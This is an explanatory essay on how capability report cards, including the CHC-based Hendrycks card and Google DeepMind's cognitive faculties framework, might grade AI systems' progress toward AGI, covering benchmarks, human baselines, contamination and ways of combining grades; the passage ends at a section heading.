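# What a capability report card would need to show before an AI system counts as a step toward AGI

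## General intelligence, narrow systems and the idea of a report card

A capability report card is a set of grades for an AI system, one for each of many abilities (reasoning, memory, vision and so on), with evidence on how well those abilities work together. Researchers use these cards to judge progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the breadth and level of cognitive ability of a capable adult human. They need one whenever a system does something no machine has done before and someone calls it a step toward AGI. Such claims are sometimes true, but only when the achievement gives the system something it can use on other problems or removes a weakness that was limiting its other abilities. Researchers can't tell from a record score on one kind of problem whether either has happened.

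### Three definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" comes from a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that can take over in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared whether these systems could replace people in tasks ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle, and did not require them to copy the brain or be conscious.

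Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 without knowing that Gubrud had already used it in a paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book they edited in 2007. The book defines AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that solve many kinds of complex problems in many contexts and can learn to handle problems unknown to them when they were built. This definition does not use human performance as a standard. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel (2007) remark that human intelligence is "not all that general", since most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

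The most recent of the three, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI by human performance. An AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. The paper tests ten abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people, and a score of 100% means AGI.

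A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a system does every desk job in a factory as well as the staff do, but can learn nothing after its release. It arguably meets Gubrud's definition, though his word "acquire" could be read to exclude it. It fails the 2007 definition because it could not adapt if the factory switched to a product nobody foresaw. It also scores below 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because one of their ten abilities is storing new memories. A program that can learn anything, but slowly and only to the standard of a ten-year-old, would plausibly meet the 2007 definition, but it would fail the other two. So "a step toward AGI" could mean covering more jobs, learning better, or repairing a weak ability, and people who disagree about a particular system may simply mean different things by the phrase.

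There are other definitions besides these three. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of competing definitions, and the most demanding requires an AI to do everything cognitive better than the smartest humans.

### Paid work as the yardstick

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The idea is older than the company. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, wrote in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) takes its goal from him.

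Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure what well-educated individuals commonly can do. They chose not to use economic measures, which are appealing because the data are already collected. An economy depends on the specialized know-how of millions of people, which no one person has, so a test built on it would measure what they call "economy-level AI". They also warn that their own score does not directly predict automation, and they leave economic measurement to others.

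*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) prefers the economic definition because it concerns what systems can do and comes with a unit of measurement, but finds two faults in it. Some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear price. Economic value also appears only once somebody deploys the system, so a legal or social obstacle could stop a machine from counting as AGI without changing the machine itself.

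Another problem is that a thousand separate programs, each good at one job, could in principle do most paid work without any of them being general. OpenAI's wording does not clearly exclude this, because it uses the plural "systems". Nilsson partly anticipated the problem when he argued against pursuing automation through special-purpose systems and in favor of one general-purpose system that people could teach.

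### Narrow and general

*The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) defines generality in a way that addresses the case of the thousand programs. A narrow system, such as the chess computer Deep Blue or the Go program AlphaGo, excels at specific tasks but cannot apply its resources outside a fairly small domain. General intelligence is the ability to use "the same core suite of cognitive resources" on a wide range of different tasks. On this view, a human is more intelligent than AlphaGo because she can apply the same mental abilities to vastly more tasks, regardless of her speed or her skill at arithmetic.

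General intelligence involves using the same resources for many different tasks, and a list of skills can't show whether a system does this, however long the list is. A switchboard could send each request to one of a thousand narrow programs and, on those thousand tasks, match a person who can do all of them. But it would have no program for task 1,001, it couldn't handle a request that needs the tax and translation programs at once, and improving its chess program wouldn't improve the other 999. The person would at least have a chance of doing the new task, combining the two skills, and applying what they learn in one task to others.

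Looking for shared resources is mostly compatible with measuring AI without examining its internal workings, as most people who measure it try to do. Morris and colleagues make "capabilities, not processes" the first of their principles for defining AGI, and Burnell and colleagues likewise take no position on mechanisms. Shevlin and colleagues propose to look for shared resources in a system's behavior, by testing whether it carries information from one domain into another, retains it over long periods, and corrects its own errors. In a competition they launched, the Animal-AI Olympics, artificial agents explored a simulated playground and then faced problems from animal-cognition research on which they had no practice.

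The account's verdict on the state of AI is dated because it predates ChatGPT and similar language models, in which a single network writes essays, computer code and translations. On a literal reading of the account, such a model already uses the same resources on many tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that these models were already AGIs because they discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues answer that breadth is not enough when the model writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct. Their answer seems right, but it concedes that the models are broad. It is therefore now more useful to ask how far a modern language model shares resources across tasks, and where that sharing fails, than to ask whether it is narrow or general.

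Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists to be measured. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* In her view, different problems need different abilities, and those abilities can be in tension. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. This is a good argument against a single score, but if anything it supports a report card with separate grades.

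Researchers also disagree about what narrow work is worth. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, also in Scientific American, "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought the field had become preoccupied with single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the label as a put-down and notes that many of those narrow projects later helped to advance machine intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel grant that solving isolated subproblems helps, but less than most people believe, because the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Neither side offers a measurement. They may both be right, since Bryson is talking about methods that other people later adopt, while Pennachin and Goertzel are talking about whether a component will fit into a larger system. A narrow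 system can contribute to later progress toward AGI without being closer to AGI itself, but a report card can only assess the system's own capabilities.

### The Levels of AGI grid

"More capable" can mean better at something or better at more things, and public arguments about AI tend to confuse the two. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish performance, which is how a system compares with people on a given task, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. They place each system in a grid with levels of performance as rows and "narrow" and "general" as columns.

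| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people working through a computer service |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
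| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | not yet achieved |

The placements are approximate and describe the systems of 2023, so the "not yet achieved" entries are not evidence about today's systems. The layout, which separates narrow systems from general ones, has held up better. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human scientist, but it is still in the narrow column because a higher level of performance on a narrow task doesn't move a system into the general column.

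The grid also explains why people talk past each other about when AGI will arrive, since they use the term for different levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at level 1, Legg's at level 2 and OpenAI's at level 4.

To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to give a figure for "most", but they expect a very high percentage, probably short of 100. They also do not list the tasks or settle whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because that only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

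The table's two columns are also coarse, because defining generality as a range makes it a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the columns with five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks for AI agents, reports their objection that the original scheme makes generality all-or-nothing. More levels help a little, but two systems with equally broad coverage can have entirely different gaps, and no single scale of breadth will show where the gaps are. Morris and colleagues observe that the language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. They suggest that developers publish this mixture of levels for each model, which would already provide most of a report card.

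### From a task to a grade

Grading an AI system requires distinguishing four terms, which a bus timetable can illustrate. A task is a single problem, such as working out which bus gets a visitor to the hospital before ten o'clock. A benchmark is a set of such problems, say two hundred, with fixed answers and a marking scheme. An ability is a capacity used to produce the answers that is also useful for other tasks. For example, a person who reads a table, keeps two times in mind and reasons backward from a deadline does much the same with a recipe or a tax form. The human baseline is how a sample of people score on the same two hundred questions under the same conditions.

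It is easy to fail to test people and machines under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. If the machine can look up a journey planner and the people have only the printed sheet, the comparison is invalid. The choice of people also matters. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, which excludes anyone who cannot read a timetable and raises the score a machine has to beat. A machine that gets 90% of the answers right might beat most of the first sample but score below the median of the second.

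The riskiest inference is from a benchmark score to an ability. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so a person's score on a timetable question is some guide to how she would manage a tax form. Nobody can assume this of a machine, whose training data may have included the timetable. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that a machine with a given score on the bar exam or the SAT will not necessarily be able to do what a human with that score can do.

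A report card that is to support a claim about AGI therefore has to answer five questions.

1. How good is the system at each ability, and compared with whom?
2. How broad is its competence? Burnell and colleagues expect that a significant weakness in even one of their ten faculties would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do.
3. How well do the abilities combine? The visitor may have to read the timetable, notice that the road is closed and ask a driver for help, all on one trip. Pennachin and Goertzel list the unified use of general and specialized abilities among their requirements for AGI, and separate grades cannot show it.
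4. How well does the system learn? No developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use, which is why Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality.
5. How much of the performance is the system's own? A modern AI product is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way of managing long tasks. Burnell and colleagues would grade the whole package, built-in tools included. They admit the awkward consequence: a better harness makes the model look more intelligent, much as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

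## Which abilities are graded, and how each grade is set

Grading an AI system's abilities requires deciding which abilities to grade, which tests to use for each, and what score is good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from a theory of human intelligence and graded two models by hand. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a different list and much stricter testing, but they have published no grades of real systems. The grades that people quote therefore come from the less strict procedure used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

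### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Hendrycks card is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is derived from test scores. Psychologists give many short tests to a large group of people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. For instance, people who are good at defining words tend to be good at general-knowledge questions too, and this correlation is stronger than the one between defining words and mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists then use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that could account for the whole pattern of correlations.

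The result has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as associative memory and spatial scanning. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is a general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Kevin McGrew, who merged Carroll's model with that of Cattell and Horn, listed 16 broad abilities and also co-wrote the Hendrycks card. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how the 16 became ten. Six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, were dropped. General and specialist knowledge were combined into one row, and long-term memory was split into two, one for storing things and one for retrieving them. The card still gives one point for a physical skill, moving a virtual mouse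 quickly.

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition. They note that almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time have moved toward it since the late 1990s, though they also refer readers to published criticism of it. This validation was done on people and concerns how they differ. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists, doesn't affect differences in scores and so produces no factor. A machine could still lack that ability, so factor analysis of human scores cannot show that a list of abilities is complete for machines. The Hendrycks card does test some of these abilities, for example with questions about whether an event in a video is physically possible.

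### The ten rows

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points out of 100, which a system earns through the smaller abilities that make it up. Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | What earns the 10 points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | commonsense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
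| Reading and writing | letters and words (1), reading (3), writing (3), English usage (3) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction (2), induction (4), theory of mind (2), planning (1), adaptation (1) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | text (2), sound (2), images and video (4), combinations of these (2) | 2 | 4 |
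| Long-term memory storage | associations (4), the gist of stories and events (3), exact recall (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency (6), avoiding made-up facts (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perception (4), generating images and video (3), visual reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech recognition (4), voice (3), speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgment (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
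| Speed | ten simple tasks against the clock (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is 57, 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Ten of those points are for vision and hearing, and two more are for working memory that involves images or combinations of media. Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4 as unable to handle pictures or sound at all, so about 40% of the rise came from new kinds of input and output. Those 12 points are a real gain in breadth, but the other 18, nearly all in reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing, are better evidence of improved thinking. The rise from 27 to 57 therefore does not mean that intelligence doubled.

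The rules for earning a point vary widely from row to row. In science, a top mark on the Advanced Placement exams (university-level exams for American high-school students) in any two of physics, chemistry and biology earns both points, so a model that knows no biology can still get full marks. In visual perception, a model gets 2 points for proficiency at one of five tasks and 4 for proficiency at all five, with no intermediate score for three or four. In speech recognition, a model earns 2 points if it gets fewer than 5.83% of words wrong on clean recordings, and another 2 if it gets fewer than 12.69% wrong on harder ones. For most tests of long-term memory, the tester presents a story, a face or a phone number, lets 48 hours' worth of other experience go by, and then asks about it in a new session.

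A point also doesn't always represent the same level of human ability. A speed point requires the speed of an average well-educated adult, while the top marks for induction require a result that only one person in ten reaches. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 would describe someone "highly proficient" across all the tests, not simply a person with a college degree. Hardly anyone would get 100, so headlines that use this score to report how far a machine is from "human level" can mislead.

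### From a test item to a grade: on-the-spot reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning, called fluid reasoning in CHC, is the ability to solve new problems that habit and memorized methods can't solve. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for it, based on five tests.

Deduction is worth 2 points. In a typical problem, Mark either went to the gym or visited his teacher last night. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. He would visit his teacher only if they had an appointment, and they had none. He therefore did not visit his teacher, which means he went to the gym and did not drive. A system earns both points if it gets 86% of such problems right on the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark, the score Hendrycks and colleagues give as the human level. GPT-5 earned both points.

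Hendrycks and colleagues test induction, worth 4 points, with Raven's Progressive Matrices. In each puzzle, a grid of patterns follows a hidden rule and the test-taker chooses the missing piece. They keep two private sets of these puzzles and give each puzzle both as a picture and as a description in words. For each form, they convert the result to a percentile among people. A system gets no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points at the 90th or above. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points, which could mean a good but not outstanding result in both forms, or an excellent result in words and a below-median one in pictures. These would be quite different weaknesses, but the published table gives only the sum.

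Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or want, is worth 2 points. In one example, Mary picks up a can of chips in a supermarket and carries it to the cashier. The chips have gone moldy, and the system must judge whether Mary is likely to know, which she isn't. The system has to reach the human level on two benchmarks of this kind, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other. Planning is worth 1 point and requires at least 90% on each of two benchmarks, one of which includes trips with fixed dates and limited flights. GPT-5 earned all 3 points.

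The last point is for adaptation, measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards that differ in color, shape and number without being told the rule. The tester says only whether each choice was right. Once the person has worked out the rule, such as sorting by color, it changes without warning, and they have to notice from the feedback that it no longer works and find the new one. Making fewer than 15 errors in total earns the point. GPT-5 did not earn it, so its total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7.

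This zero is easy to overlook because it lowers the total score by only one point out of 100. Of the five tests, card sorting most directly measures whether a system gives up a rule when evidence contradicts it. A system that never does so could still score 9 out of 10 for reasoning. Anyone who cares about how a system copes with change should look at the individual test scores in this row as well as the total.

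### Grading by hand

A computer program can't grade everything on the Hendrycks card. Hendrycks and colleagues insist that their definition describes tasks rather than a dataset. For some abilities, a benchmark score is "sufficient" for a point, subject to checks that the system hasn't memorized the answers. For others, such as theory of mind, a score is only "necessary", and the grader has to decide what else to require. Some tasks have no benchmark, so a grader must judge, for example, whether a voice saying "Wait, you mean the tickets were free this whole time?" sounds natural, or whether an essay is well organized.

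The paper accepts that different people will arrive at different grades, and it invites readers to do their own grading and to decide whether someone else's is reasonable. The advantage is that graders can use the best test available at the time, whereas a fixed dataset goes out of date once systems master it. But each of the two models has only one published set of grades, so nobody can tell how much graders would disagree. If two careful graders could differ by five points, a three-point rise would be little evidence of improvement. A second team could measure the disagreement with little effort by grading the same model independently.

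The grades also depend on settings. The GPT-5 grades come from its "Auto" mode, which automatically sets how long the model reasons before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues say GPT-5 is often slow in its "thinking" mode, which counts against it in the speed row. A setting that raises the reasoning grade could therefore lower the speed grade, so anyone comparing two models needs to use the same setting for the whole card.

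### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. Instead of relying mainly on correlations among test scores, they drew on a wider range of evidence that includes laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They propose eight basic faculties:

- perception, or taking in information from the senses;
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions;
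- attention, or focusing on what matters for the task;
- learning, or acquiring new knowledge and skills;
- memory, or keeping information over time;
- reasoning, or drawing valid conclusions;
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking;
- executive functions, which include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between approaches.

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once.

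Their testing procedure is stricter than the one Hendrycks and colleagues used. Each test should isolate one ability, so that a failure shows what is wrong. The questions should be private, and an independent third party should check them and the results. Every faculty needs several tests in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability. The tests should also range from tasks people find easy to tasks at the limit of human ability, since some things that are easy for people are hard for machines.

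A representative sample of adults then takes the same tests, and the system's grade for each faculty is the percentage of them it outperforms. This grade is more detailed than a points score. A system that beats 89% of people on Raven's puzzles and one that beats 51% both get 1 point under the Hendrycks rule, but they would be far apart on a DeepMind profile.

Someone still has to combine many test results into one score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that a simple aggregate would do, but they suggest that item response theory, a statistical method, might do better. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, so a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. They also want error margins around every grade, because the tests may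 be poor or may not isolate the faculty, and because a system can give very different answers to the same question asked twice. The Hendrycks grades have no error margins.

The framework comes with three hypothetical profiles. One system falls below the human median in at least one faculty, one is above the median in all ten, and one is at or near the top of the human range in all ten. Burnell and colleagues describe the second system as matching at least half of the human sample, which understates how rare such a profile would be in a person. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰, or 1,024) would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, so the true share is higher, but still well below half.

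### The Kaggle contest and the search for real profiles

To turn the framework into grades, researchers need tests that do not yet exist. Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind launched a contest to fill these gaps with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced that entries would be open from March 17 to April 16, 2026, with results to follow on June 1. The $200,000 in prizes included $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

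In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, one of the winners, describes Turn Bench, which won a prize in the executive-functions track. It consists of simple turn-based games whose conditions change partway through. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Then the goal changes, and the player may have to drop the plan. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then wrote that it must finish what it had started, and kept building.

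The battle games in Turn Bench resemble Pokémon. Each side has three creatures, and the player has to discover by trial which creature beats which. The open model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, then spent roughly the next ten turns rechecking the bad matches. The hidden rules reversed at about the time it committed to a choice. All five human testers found these games trivial. The adaptation point on the Hendrycks card is meant to catch this kind of failure, but the card has only one test for it, while Turn Bench has 800 scenarios.

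Five testers are not a representative sample of adults, and some of the scoring uses shortcuts. To save money, the program awards a win in the farm games as soon as a model changes to the right strategy. zxsimon found that models that changed strategy correctly almost always went on to win, so the shortcut probably does little harm. Still, the score doesn't measure whether a model carries out its new strategy.

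Another entrant, in the metacognition track, published scores for seven models. According to the summary of *Prajna-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and GPT-5.4 second with 0.53, while Gemma-3-27B, a small open model from Google, came last with 0.30. Each model answered 100 items in three runs. These are the entrant's own figures and cover only one of ten faculties, so they may be a useful part of a profile but are not a complete one.

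No real system appears to have a published profile across all ten DeepMind faculties, and no 2026 model appears to have been fully graded on the Hendrycks card. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed grades for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also relies on the 2025 scores. GPT-5's zeros for adaptation and for storing memories describe a 2025 product, so the tests would have to be run again to show whether current models score the same.

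### Metacognition, social ability, speed and movement

Two cards could give the same system quite different reports because they have different rows, and metacognition is the clearest example. Burnell and colleagues treat it as a whole faculty, but the Hendrycks card has no row for it. The closest thing on that card is the 4 points for not making up facts, which a system earns by giving false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on the SimpleQA benchmark without looking anything up. A system that often doesn't know the answer but reliably admits it could do well on that test, so it measures part of metacognition. It doesn't show whether a system acts on its own doubts. zxsimon considered testing this with a betting game, in which a model answers or abstains and stakes money on its choice. If the payoffs are right and the model is trying to maximize its winnings, the size of the bet shows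 how confident it is, whatever it claims.

The gap is smaller for social ability. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition one of their composite faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over three rows, with empathy under commonsense, reading facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. They can fairly claim to have covered it, but a reader who wants to know how a system handles people would have to look in all three rows, and only the 2 points for theory of mind are labeled as social.

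Speed has a full row on the Hendrycks card and none in the DeepMind taxonomy. Burnell and colleagues consider it important, since a self-driving car that spots a hazard too late is no use, but they note that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it across all the faculties rather than treat it as a separate one. That seems better, because one way to test reading speed on the Hendrycks card is to measure how long a model takes to begin its reply to a prompt of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A company could gain a point toward AGI on this test by buying faster chips, without changing the model.

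Designers include or omit movement depending on whether they think general intelligence needs a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "its actuators or sensors". Burnell and colleagues include the control of a body or robot as one kind of generation. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also starts from CHC but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor abilities, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. Its ranking is meant to judge how well programs explain human analogy-making, not to test for AGI. Although both designs cite the same theory, a perfect disembodied mind could get 100 on the Hendrycks card and no more than half marks on this one. The AI Capability Indicators (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and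 Development (OECD), which rate the state of AI on nine scales with five levels each, also cover physical abilities, with one scale for manipulating objects and another for robotic intelligence. Other scales cover social interaction and metacognition.

The two schemes also treat school subjects differently. The Hendrycks card has two rows for mathematics, reading and writing, worth 20 points in total, and GPT-5 scores all 20. Burnell and colleagues have no separate row for mathematics. They treat it partly as knowledge, which falls under memory, and partly as problem solving in a particular domain. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but otherwise ordinary would therefore stand out on the Hendrycks card and be much harder to spot on a DeepMind profile.

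*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits the CHC approach with taking its rows from a theory that existed before the argument about AI, so the choice of rows is not arbitrary. A developer can't pass by excelling at a favorable selection of abilities, and nobody can quietly drop a row after seeing the results. But the paper adds that the theory does not determine how to adapt the tests for machines, how to weight them or who certifies the result. The people who design the card make those choices and need to disclose them.

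### Contamination

A test question is contaminated if it, or something very close to it, appeared in the system's training data. The system may then give the right answer from memory, so a question meant to test reasoning tests recall instead. Much of the Hendrycks card uses public material, such as past exam papers and well-known benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on data similar or identical to the tests. They propose rewording the questions or using new ones of the same kind. A grader could change the problem about Mark so that he did have an appointment, and see whether the system still gives the old answer.

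Rewording exposes a system that has memorized particular questions. It is less effective against one that has practiced on thousands of similar problems, because the practice helps with the reworded version too. For a test of school mathematics this hardly matters, since practice is how people learn it as well. It matters a lot for on-the-spot reasoning, where the problems are supposed to be new. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test depends on the person not knowing that the rule will change, but any model trained on psychology textbooks has read that it will. (GPT-5 got no point for it even so, which suggests that knowing about a trick and acting on the knowledge are different things.)

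Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions private, because a test is weak evidence of general intelligence if the system has already seen the answers or the strategies for solving it. Private questions are the better defense, but they have drawbacks. Outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they haven't seen, so the framework also needs independent auditors. Running a private test on a commercial model also normally means sending the questions to the company's servers, so the test may stop being private within months.

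### Human tests and machine minds

Even a test with fresh questions may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. One of the Hendrycks tests for naming things quickly uses the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" printed in blue ink and name the ink color. They are slower than when the word and the ink agree, because they read the word automatically and it interferes with naming the color. A system earns the point if the delay is under 90 milliseconds. A short delay is a sign of good control over a habit in a person, but it may not indicate any particular ability in a machine that processes words and colors in a completely different way.

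The general version of this objection comes from *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which examines how proposals for measuring AGI use CHC. A score can describe how a system did on a set of questions. Someone may then treat the score as a measure of an ability, and use that ability to predict how the system will do at something else. Each step needs its own evidence. A system that gets the same score every time it takes a test has a stable score, but that doesn't show that the ability named at the top of the row exists inside the system.

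One of its findings suggests that machine abilities may not correlate with one another the way human abilities do, and that the pattern may change from one year to the next. On a set of four benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 92% of the differences among models in 2023 and 2024, so a model that was better at one benchmark was nearly always better at the others. The figure fell to 64% after models that reason at length before answering appeared. Four benchmarks is a small sample, but CHC rests on more than a century of human data, and a pattern that one engineering change can alter this much is a poor basis for a report card with fixed rows.

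When researchers ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires designed for people, the ranking did not match how the models behaved on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The questionnaires measure stated attitudes, which can easily differ from a model's behavior, whereas a logic puzzle tests performance directly. The result should therefore concern people who test the values of AI systems more than people who test their reasoning.

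Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They warn that Raven's puzzles, which strongly predict how people do on other cognitive tests, may not do so for AI. They therefore treat the puzzles as a direct measure of abstract reasoning, not as a guide to overall intelligence, and give reasoning no more weight than any other row. They also acknowledge that image generation is a direct computation for a machine but often needs pencil and paper in a person, and they call it a proxy for imagination. These are good answers to the charge that they assume machines are like people, but they don't establish that the tests in a row measure one ability in a machine. To establish that, someone would have to show that models which do well on one test of induction also do well on quite different ones, and that this holds for models from other developers.

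### From a grade to real work

Most people who read a report card want to know what the system will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim to predict that. Burnell and colleagues expect grades to be connected to performance for theoretical reasons, because a system that can't plan should struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding should do badly in complicated dealings with people. They acknowledge that this has yet to be shown empirically, and say that anyone who deploys a system should also test it on the actual job.

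The winner of the executive-functions prize, zxsimon, is more doubtful and sees no reason to assume that a good score on a general test carries over to real tasks. zxsimon thinks the link gets weaker the less the test resembles the work. Decades of research connect people's test scores to their job performance, but little such research exists for language models. A good test should therefore either closely resemble the real use or give stable results across many wordings and settings, and by zxsimon's own account Turn Bench does neither. A score also depends on how well the prompt brings out what the model can do, so a low grade may reflect a bad prompt rather than a missing ability.

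The doubt is reasonable, and an experiment could resolve it. Researchers could grade a few dozen models on every row and write down in advance which ones they expect to fail at which kinds of work, such as keeping a two-week project on schedule or handling an angry customer. Then they could check the predictions on tasks and models that weren't used to design the tests. A row that improved the predictions would belong on the card as a guide to real work. If planning grades were unrelated to whether projects finished on time, the designers would have to change the test or explain what the grade is for.

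## How separate grades become one verdict

Judging how close a system is to AGI means combining its ten grades and deciding how much a strong grade can make up for a weak one. Decision theorists call this compensability. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, so a point in any row can replace a point in any other. GPT-5's grades, as percentages in the order of the card's rows, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, with an average of 57. The zero is for storing long-term memories.

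### Averages and weights

The average of 57 doesn't show that one of GPT-5's ten grades is zero. A system with 57 in every row would have the same average, although it would be much worse than GPT-5 at mathematics and much better at remembering last week's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its performance. That comparison is an argument against averaging, because an average lets strong components make up for a failed one, and in an engine they can't.

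One possible remedy is to weight the rows differently. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a slow system can still learn and reason, while a system that stores nothing can't build on experience, so a zero for speed shouldn't lower the overall score as much as a zero for memory storage. Reynolds would base the weights mainly on how closely each ability correlates with the general factor in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. An illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to storing and retrieving memories, and 6% to speed.

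With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64, because memory storage counts for 7% instead of 10% and GPT-5's best rows count for more. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and wants developers to report the equal-weight score as well, but different weights wouldn't solve the problem, because a zero in a weighted average can't lower the score by more than the weight of its row. A zero in memory storage would pull an otherwise perfect system below 50 only if that row had more than half the total weight.

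### Generalized means

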